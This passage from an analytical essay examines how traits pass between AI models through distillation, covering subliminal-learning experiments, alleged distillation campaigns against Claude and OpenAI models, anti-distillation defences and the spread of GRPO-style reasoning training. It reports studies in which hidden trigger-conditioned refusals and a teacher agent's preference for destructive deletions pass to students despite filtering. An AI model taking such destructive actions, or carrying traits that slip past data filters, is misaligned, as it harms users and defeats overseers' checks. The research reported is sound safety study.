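| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 |

Granite inherited most of the difference between the Qwen teachers, but the Granite students of the Mistral teachers were practically identical. The six ratios average 0.48, just over half the highest. A shared developer doesn't explain the pattern, because Ministral inherited less from Mistral's model than from Alibaba's.

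Ministral showed almost no subliminal learning in the replication when it was trained on numbers from a copy of itself. Yet it took on about half the difference between two teachers from another company when it learned from their science answers. Its resistance must therefore depend on the trait, the training data or the training settings.

#### Why these ratios are not heritabilities

A heritability is a slope fitted to many parents and their offspring, whereas Tang and Yen's ratio is the slope between two points that they chose to place far apart. The slope can be quite different elsewhere. The unmodified Qwen teacher, which avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, provides a third point:

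| Teacher | Teacher's harm avoidance | Qwen student's harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| Unmodified | 50.6% | 45.6% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% |

The ratio is 14.6/25.7, or 0.57, between the first two teachers. It is 13.2/5.7, or 2.3, between the last two, so their students differed more than twice as much as the teachers did. If commercial models all fall within a narrow range of harm avoidance, the ratio over the whole range is weak evidence of how differences among them are inherited.

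The experiment also gives each student one teacher and no other new influence. A commercial model learns from many sources, and the amount of rivals' output among them varies by company. If a tenth of a model's post-training text came from one teacher, and influence were proportional to the amount of text, a ratio of 0.75 would shrink to 0.075. But any resemblance due to shared public data would wrongly appear as heredity in a plot of supposed parents and offspring.

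Later training also reduces inherited differences, but by varying amounts. Tang and Yen trained the students of the harm-accepting and unmodified teachers to prefer the safer of two answers. The Granite students' average harm avoidance rose from 36% to 69%, and the difference between them fell from 16.6 points to 7.0. The same training reduced the difference between the Qwen students only from 14.6 points to 12.8.

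### Broad knowledge and rare behaviour

A disposition such as caution can affect a model's word choice almost anywhere. Other traits show only in special circumstances. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained some Qwen and Gemma teachers on science test questions, and trained others to refuse to answer when a prompt met a hidden condition but otherwise behave normally. The students came from the same model families as their teachers.

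Knowledge measured by tests passed to students through both text and probabilities. Training on the teachers' answers to unrelated questions raised four students' average score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 26.3% to 31.1%. Training on the teachers' probabilities produced the same average. The gains were smaller when the teachers supplied only number sequences.

A control makes the GPQA result from training on numbers look doubtful. One student gained 3.5 points from the numbers of a teacher that had been trained on the test, but it also gained 2.0 points from the numbers of a teacher that had not. The difference is 3 of 198 questions. On ARC-Challenge, a larger test of school science, the same comparison gave a difference of 8.9 points, which is much stronger evidence.

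The hidden refusal behaved differently. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of the time when the condition held, but students trained on text refused 1.7% of the time, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 20.5% of the time on average, and 85.5% at most.

The two loss functions explain most of this. If the training questions never meet the condition, the teacher never refuses, so its text contains no refusals to learn from. But refusal may still be slightly more likely than it would otherwise be, which shifts the teacher's probabilities a little at every position. A student trained to match those probabilities can learn from that shift.

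Nearly all of these results come from single runs on small models, so the exact percentages may not hold up, but the contrast between 1.7% and 20.5% is averaged over four models and four conditions. It suggests that a company that can see only a rival model's text is much more likely to copy the model's general tendencies than behavior it shows only in rare circumstances, unless the company's questions happen to create those circumstances.

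### Habits of agents

Agents act as well as write, so a student could also inherit a way of working. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files. The researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion and trained the students on the rest.

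The students faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which an agent could either delete something or take a reversible action. Llama students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Not all of that increase came from the teacher's preference for deleting. A student whose teacher had learned from the same 150 tasks, with a reversible action in place of each deletion, reached 6.9%, and a student whose teacher had learned unrelated harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Learning from short plans apparently made students act immediately, and some of those actions were destructive. A second test, which let agents investigate before acting, gave better evidence that the preference itself passed to students. Both control students stayed near the original model's 3.2%, while the biased teacher's students still reached 24.9%.

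The effect also varied widely between training runs, with three runs of the first experiment giving 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When a Qwen student learned from the Llama teacher, the average over three runs was 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for untrained Qwen. One of those runs gave only 3.6%, so this is weak evidence for transfer between model families.

It is not clear what carried the preference. The plans that survived the filter were, if anything, more cautious than those of the teacher trained on reversible actions, so a student that copied them should have become safer. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls'. Dang and colleagues suggest that the pattern of missing plans could itself be a signal, in which case checking the remaining plans one by one would not reveal it.

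They also trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions only when a certain phrase was present, and its students did not inherit this preference. The result agrees with that of Mansurov and colleagues, but the preference may have failed to pass on only because this teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

Outside such constructed cases, the clearest example is the programming agent that learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Agent trajectories as programs* compares how often agents follow one action with another, using a measure that is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with nothing in common. The student differed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.25, whereas models from different generations of the same family differed by 0.52. The most distinctive habit of both the student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was running a test immediately after creating a file. The comparison does not include the student's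 base model, a version of Qwen. Some of the resemblance may therefore predate distillation, so these figures can't give a transmission ratio.

### One trait at a time

The table puts these results together. A dash means that none of the experiments above tested the combination.

| Trait | Text, same base model | Text, different base model | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite animal | Strong in some models, almost absent in others | Little or none in most cases | — |
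| Name the model gives itself | — | Passed from Qwen to Gemma in all five cases | — |
| Harm avoidance | — | Ratios from 0.01 to 0.88 | 0.24 and 0.29, with the teacher scoring the student's own text |
| Knowledge of test questions | Modest gains | Modest gains within a family | Similar gains |
| Refusal under a hidden condition | None | None within a family | 20.5% on average, up to 85.5% |
| Preference for deleting | Strong on average, erratic between runs | Weak evidence | — |
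| Order of actions in programming | — | Close resemblance, without a control | — |

A student can inherit one trait from its teacher without inheriting the rest, and assuming otherwise is the most common mistake. Tang and Yen's two Granite students differed by 23.5 points in how often they protected people at a cost to the business, but they complied with harmful requests at nearly the same rate (22% and 23%). Both tests are supposed to measure safety, so someone who had run only the second would have concluded that the students had inherited nothing.

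## How much companies train on rivals' outputs

The distillation experiments worked because the researchers chose the teacher and could train a second student without it. Nobody outside the companies can do that with a commercial model. Most of the evidence about commercial models comes from companies accusing their rivals, and it is much stronger evidence that a rival collected answers than of what the rival's models inherited from those answers.

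### The accusations

Anthropic (2026), in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about programming and using software tools. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot, on similar skills and image recognition, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, some of which asked Claude to reason through problems or grade answers.

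Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's collection while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A family tree that listed the teacher only as "Claude" would therefore treat two different models as one.

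In the same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google documented a campaign of over 100,000 prompts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Google did not identify particular culprits.

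On September 30, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in July, so most of what this campaign collected probably came too late to train it.

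The companies making these accusations stand to gain from them. Anthropic used its report to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which would also hold back the companies it accused. Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, because only the companies that run the models have the access records.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

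### Teachers younger than their students

A developer can only distill a model that already exists, so release dates provide a check on this advisory. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and the first R1 in January 2025.

| Listed teacher | First public release |
|---|---|
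| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. At least eight of the twelve teachers came out after the first R1. Some came out too late to fit even the dates the agencies give. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* dates GPT-5's release to August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out a month after that.

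The list could still be right about later versions, because DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing new versions of V3 until December. But it is weak evidence about the first versions, whose low cost caused the original alarm. The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. But that figure comes from the report on the first V3, and most of the listed models cannot have been used to train that version. Just Security recounts that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, which is better evidence for this period.

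The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, only weeks before Kimi K3 came out. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have any effect. MiniMax's switch within a day shows that a company can start collecting data from a new model almost at once, but filtering the data and training on it take much longer.

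Moonshot's listed teachers also include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so Moonshot would not have needed to evade any restrictions to learn from it.

### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common way for models to learn from one another, and said that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In Xinhua's account, the ministry mainly disputed that the six companies had done anything wrong, and didn't specifically deny that they had trained on American models' answers.

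*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University, argues that distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot transfer a model's architecture or the techniques that make it cheap to run, which is where much of the Chinese companies' original work lies. This is right as far as heredity is concerned, because a student can learn its teacher's behaviour from text that doesn't reveal most of how the teacher was built.

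The analysis is less convincing when it cites Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Anysphere, as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model. Anysphere built Composer 2 on the weights of Kimi K2.5, so it is a derivative rather than a distilled model. Anysphere says about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into its own training.

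### What the exchange counts can show

The agencies infer largely from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy. Judging that scale requires converting exchanges into tokens and comparing the total with the amount of text that companies normally use in post-training.

In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on the site Interconnects, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together would have collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For comparison, the set of example answers for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, had 20 billion tokens.

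For heredity, the more important number is the teacher's share of the student's training text:

$$\text{share} = \frac{k\,n\,t}{k\,n\,t + B}$$

Here n is the number of exchanges, t the tokens per exchange, k the fraction that the company keeps after filtering, and B the amount of post-training text from other sources. Suppose a company keeps a tenth of the text it collects and adds that to 20 billion tokens of other text. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would collect 130 billion tokens and keep 13 billion, which would make up 13/(13 + 20), or 39%, of its post-training text.

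| Company | Tokens collected | Tokens kept | Claude's share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.15–0.38 billion | 1–2% |
| Moonshot | 34–85 billion | 3.4–8.5 billion | 15–30% |
| MiniMax | 130–325 billion | 13–33 billion | 39–62% |

If Claude's influence is proportional to the amount of its text that a company trains on, the average transmission ratio of 0.48 in Tang and Yen's experiments would fall to between 0.19 and 0.30 for MiniMax, between 0.07 and 0.14 for Moonshot and less than 0.01 for DeepSeek. Inheritance from Claude could then be measurable in MiniMax's models but would be almost absent from DeepSeek's.

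These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If MiniMax kept every exchange, Claude's share would be 87% to 94%. If it kept a tenth of them and they averaged only 1,000 tokens, the share would be 6%. The only safe conclusion is that the three companies differ enormously, since MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek.

Combining the companies' totals hides this difference. CNAS cites an estimate that the example answers used to train R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens, and argues that even a third of the total taken from Claude would be orders of magnitude larger. A third would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share, 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, is smaller than the R1 set.

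A count also mixes exchanges that serve different purposes. CNAS distinguishes four purposes: producing new training material, extracting reasoning, cleaning existing data and grading another model's answers. A student model trained directly on Claude's text may pick up Claude's phrasing as well as its skills. When Claude only grades, the student writes the answers and Claude's grades determine which ones are rewarded in training. This could pass on Claude's preferences, but probably not its turns of phrase. Even less is likely to carry over if a company asks Claude to invent problems and then trains its own model to solve them.

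The counts show that a company had contact with a particular model, when it did, and which skills it was after. They don't show how much of the text the company used, in which of its models, or what remained in those models after later training. The counts are minimums because they leave out undetected campaigns.

Alternatively, researchers can look for signs of distillation in the student's own behaviour. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* examines a model's mistakes about its own identity and how similar its answers are to those of other models. By this measure, most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, but Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao do not. However, base models score higher than post-trained models, although one would expect the opposite because companies do much of their distillation during post-training. The method may partly be detecting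 AI-written text from the public web, or similarities unrelated to copying.

### How much the students gain

Independent researchers have mostly studied how much distillation improves a model's abilities. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could let a company approach the best models' general abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

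Part of the evidence is an experiment by DeepSeek, which trained Qwen models of different sizes on answers from R1. These are the scores that Epoch AI gives for two mathematics tests and a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
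| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scored within 14 points of its teacher on the easier mathematics but 51 points below it on the harder. How much a student inherits therefore depends on its size as well as on the teaching, and size matters most for difficult skills.

Epoch AI estimates that this kind of distillation needs only about 4 billion tokens of text. DeepSeek's share of the Claude exchanges was small, but if those exchanges were well chosen, 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens could have made a real difference to a narrow skill, even if they were a tiny part of the training text. Lambert nevertheless thinks the effect was negligible and that a small team was probably running an experiment.

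*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that people have greatly exaggerated distillation's contribution. It says that a rival's answers mostly help a model to start reasoning, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, which worked but was less efficient. The researcher also compares distillation to the American practice of paying human experts to write out their solutions. Zyphra distils from other models, so the researcher has an interest in making this argument, but Lambert also thinks that distillation is becoming less important as companies do more reinforcement learning.

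CNAS replies, in effect, that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if they gained nothing from it. I don't think the two views conflict as much as they seem to. Distillation may be worth the effort because it is far cheaper than hiring experts, even if a company could manage without it.

Measuring the effect of distillation directly is impractical for now, because it would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models do relatively well in science and programming, but this may be because these skills are easy to distil or because the companies prioritised them.

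Epoch AI tested this indirectly, reasoning that companies that learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments of their own and so should be able to use a larger share of their computing power for final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits this prediction but Z.ai's does not, so the test is inconclusive.

Companies probably also differ in how much they rely on distillation. According to the blog Interconnected, China's independent AI companies depend on it more than the large technology firms, which have plenty of their own data, and losing distillation would be only a temporary setback.

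The evidence suggests that distillation is a useful shortcut, and an important one for some companies, but not the core of development at all six. It doesn't establish how much the models inherited, because a model could gain little ability from a rival's answers and still pick up the rival's habits. A habit may take far less training text to learn than a skill.

### Which traits the barriers block

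American companies have several ways to make their models harder to distil. Each blocks the inheritance of some traits better than others.

The oldest defence is to withhold the model's output probabilities. According to Interconnects, commercial services generally do not provide enough of them for a student model to match. This probably keeps rare behaviour, such as the hidden refusals described earlier, from passing to rivals' models.

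Companies also hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and show users only a summary, to make the model's problem-solving skill harder to copy. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises OpenAI's tests on programming and defensive security, in which student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries. In another internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

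But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that summarising reasoning and mildly altering answers did little to hold back students in mathematics once the students had undergone reinforcement learning. The results may disagree because the subjects differed, or because OpenAI's students received only light further training. With enough further training, a student can apparently recover much of what these defences withhold. It would have learned part of the skill on its own, so less of its resemblance to the teacher would be inherited.

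The three agencies recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A student model trained on those answers learns from a version of the teacher that ordinary users never see. Anyone who traces descent by comparing the student with the public version would therefore underestimate how much it took from the altered version.

If limits on access work, they stop rivals from copying any of a model's traits. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it says the three companies evaded this limit on a large scale. A company can also keep its strongest model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. Rivals could then train only on the outputs of older models, which would delay inheritance but not end it.

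None of these barriers is well suited to stopping the spread of style or general dispositions, such as the caution that Tang and Yen's student models picked up from correct science answers. A company can hardly remove such a trait from its answers without changing the product. Measures that protect valuable skills may therefore still let the least noticed traits pass to rivals' models. A model's name for itself could be an exception, since Lambert suspects that student models learn to call themselves Claude mainly from the hidden reasoning.

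### Distillation with permission

Much distillation breaks no rules. LawAI notes that the White House has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. Even unauthorised distillation may not infringe copyright. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) points out that copyright generally protects only works with a human author, and an AI's answers have none, although collecting them may still breach a company's terms of service.

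A company can train on an open model's outputs if the licence allows it. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines' Inkling, which was trained on text from Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 had itself learned from Claude, Inkling could have inherited traits from Claude without Thinking Machines ever sending Claude a prompt. Those traits would be weaker. For example, if each step passed on half of a difference between teachers, a quarter would remain after two steps. But Anthropic's access limits couldn't block this route, because the traits would already be in a model that anyone can download.

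The models most often used to train others may not be the most capable. Lambert reports that the makers of open reasoning datasets have found it very hard to switch to the strongest available teacher models, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. If so, a model's fitness as a teacher depends partly on how easily other models can learn from it, and traits that make a model easy to imitate could spread for that reason alone.

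Companies also distil their own models, where none of the barriers applies because they have access to the teacher's probabilities and full reasoning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes companies using distillation to compress a large model into a small one and to merge several specialist models into one. Thinking Machines deliberately strengthens heredity by using an earlier version of a model to teach the later one, which restores behaviour that fine-tuning had erased while keeping the new knowledge.

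A small model trained on a larger model's outputs can come close to it in quality. According to Epoch AI, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Because a company has full access to its own models, rare and hidden traits should pass more easily between two of them than between models from rival companies.

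## How training methods spread through publications and staff moves

Companies can also learn from a rival without using its models. Once one developer has found a better way to train, others can read about it, hire someone who has done it, or work it out for themselves. They then acquire part of the rival's training recipe, usually a single method.

Reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning is the best recent example of a training method spreading between developers. Developers reward the model when its written-out reasoning ends in the right answer, which a program can check. OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024. By March 2025 several rivals had their own, and anyone could download working code for the method.

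### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced the model o1 on September 12, 2024, gave rivals many results but little information about the method. o1 averaged 74% on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, and its scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI published a few samples of the model's reasoning but neither the algorithm nor the training data. It showed users only summaries of the reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons.

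Rivals probably benefited most from learning that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since one success persuades others that the attempt is worth the effort. Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design worked out the rest and built a rival program within seven months. It scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed about half the computing power.

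DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and, unlike OpenAI, published much of its method. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model writes 16 answers to each question and a simple program checks them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

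Here r is the reward. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. DeepSeek first applied this to a base model that had not been fine-tuned on example answers, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself went through further stages, which made its reasoning easier to read and its answers more helpful.

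GRPO derives from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a method OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO limits how far a model can change in one update, and it needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict rewards. DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in early 2024, months before o1, to do without the second model. DeepSeek therefore inherited a method from OpenAI, but one that had been public for years. OpenAI kept o1's algorithm secret, so outsiders can't tell how closely it resembles GRPO.

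The origins of other companies' reasoning models are harder to trace. Epoch AI's database dates xAI's Grok-3 mini to February 19, 2025 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to February 24, about a month after R1, which is probably too soon for DeepSeek's paper to have shaped them much. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major laboratory was already publishing research by mid-2024 on giving models more computing power when they answer.

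The reasoning models of early 2025 may therefore resemble one another partly because their makers had read the same papers years earlier. If so, treating o1 as the parent of them all would overstate heredity, just as shared web text makes unrelated models look related. o1 may mainly have led other companies to invest sooner in something they already partly knew how to do.

### A copy that fell short and then overtook

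*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, notes that DeepSeek had not fully released the implementation details. Many groups tried to fill the gaps R1's paper left, including Hugging Face, whose Open-R1 project published its own training data. The survey reports that some of these projects reached comparable performance.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and two universities, shows in unusual detail what can go wrong. DeepSeek had used its method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and reached 47 points on the AIME. The DAPO team applied a plain version of GRPO to the same base model and reached 30. They then changed one thing after another:

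| Version | AIME score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own run | 47 |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off for length | 36 |
| + letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| + penalising overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + giving every token equal weight | 42 |
| + skipping questions where all answers are right or all wrong | 50 |

The base model started near zero, so the plain copy reproduced about 64% of DeepSeek's gain (30/47). The final version beat DeepSeek's result in half as many training steps. The team added the changes in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how much each would add on its own. Skipping the uninformative questions, for example, added 8 points on top of the other changes, but might have added more or less alone.

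The second change is an example of rediscovery, because it fixed a fault that DeepSeek had also found. A common setting in PPO and GRPO lets a token's probability rise by at most a fifth in one update. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore only reach 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. With this setting the model soon gave nearly identical answers and stopped exploring, so the team raised the limit from 20% to 28%. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper, and the later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that they were right. It describes the setting as crucial and gives it a value of 10 in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, far above the usual 0.2 (a 20% limit).

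Unlike DeepSeek, the DAPO team released its training code and data, so later developers could start from the version that scored 50 without repeating the search.

### Why recipes copy badly

Written instructions often omit tacit knowledge, the things their writers know how to do but have never put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in *The TEA Set* (1974), which follows British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. Collins found no laboratory that had succeeded using only written sources. The successful ones had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

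Sometimes nobody, including the original developer, knows why a recipe works, so rivals can't copy the cause of its success. In *Uncertain Imitability* (1982), the economists Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt argued that this kind of ambiguity can keep some firms more efficient than others indefinitely, even when anyone may enter the market.

The management scholar Jan Rivkin gave another reason in *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000), which models a strategy as a set of choices that affect one another. Small errors in copying such a strategy can make the copy perform much worse, because one wrong choice also spoils the choices that depend on it.

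Suppose a recipe consists of 50 choices, and a rival copies each one correctly with probability 0.95. The chance of getting them all right is

$$0.95^{50} = 0.077$$

or 7.7%. On average, the copy contains 2.5 errors. How much they matter depends on how interdependent the choices are. Suppose that a choice does its job only if it and the k others it depends on are all correct. The expected share of choices that still do their job is then 0.95 to the power k + 1:

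| Other choices that each one depends on | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 9 | 60% |
| 49 | 7.7% |

The 7.7% figure is the worst case, in which a single error eliminates the whole gain. The DAPO team's first attempt did much better, keeping nearly two thirds of the gain.

Unlike most imitators, AI developers can also run cheap tests and compare their scores with the original's. If testing found and fixed half of the errors, each choice would be right with probability 0.975, and 28% of copies would be perfect. Released code helps even more, because it contains all the small decisions that nobody thought to mention in the paper.

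Failed copies also create new variation. An imitator that falls short will usually try to improve what it has instead of looking for the original error. In Rivkin's model, this step-by-step search tends to get stuck at a combination of choices that no single change can improve, which may not be the combination the imitator was trying to copy. DAPO's recipe is likewise new, because it drops the penalty that R1's recipe keeps for straying far from a reference model and weights long answers differently.

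This variation differs from random mutation. The DAPO team noticed its copying errors because its AIME score was too low, and it kept the changes that raised the score. A mathematics exam would not have revealed an error that made the model ruder or less honest. Copying errors in a recipe should therefore persist longest in the traits that the imitator doesn't test.

### How far followers trail leaders

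Most estimates of how quickly followers catch up compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing imitators with innovators, because many makers of open models also have much less computing power.

The estimates also measure different things. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four months, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. The leaders had therefore been gaining about 2 points a month. A follower gaining 1 point a month would need eight months to reach the leaders' current score, though it is four months behind by the first definition.

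Other estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), and *How far behind are open models*, which uses 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Overall capability of one model, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
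| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skill | 6–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first closed reasoning model | 8.5 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match two early closed agent models | 4.8 and 6 |

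Public benchmarks probably understate how far followers lag more than private ones do, because followers can tune their models to tests they can see. Cloutier and colleagues say that the time to catch up has halved with each era of AI. But there have been only three eras, and in the last step the time fell from 8.5 months to 4.8 or 6, a drop of 29% to 44%.

All of these are lags in capability. A lag in method, the time between one developer's first use of a method and another's, can be much shorter. DeepSeek released R1, which was trained to reason by reinforcement learning, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1. R1 had caught up on the AIME, scoring 79.8% to the 74% that OpenAI had announced. But it was 12.1 points behind on Cloutier and colleagues' wider set of tests, and an updated R1 closed that gap only in May 2025. DeepSeek presumably spent the extra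 months on better data and more training rather than on learning the basic method.

Release dates are a poor guide to when a company adopted a method. If the rumour about Anthropic is true, it lagged by only two weeks in adopting the method, but its first reasoning model came out more than five months after o1-preview. Release dates can also make the lag look too short, because the leader may have had the method long before outsiders heard of it. GPT-4, for example, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

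A company can catch up with a more capable rival by training on the rival's outputs, without adopting its methods. To measure how fast methods spread, researchers would therefore have to find out when each company adopted each method, from technical reports or former staff.

### What staff carry with them

New employees can bring knowledge that papers leave out, including which approaches failed. Economists have tried to measure this in other industries. Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov, in *Productivity Spillovers Across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), tracked workers who moved between Danish manufacturers. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later, by the equivalent of 0.35% a year for an average firm. The gains were larger when the new employees were more educated or skilled.

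Epoch AI cites a broader estimate that covers every way knowledge spreads between firms working on similar technology. By this estimate, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when the other firms raise their research spending by 10%. Neither figure applies directly to AI, where only a handful of people may know how to carry out the largest training runs.

The available data on AI companies are mostly counts of who moved where. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about 2. In 2025 the ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

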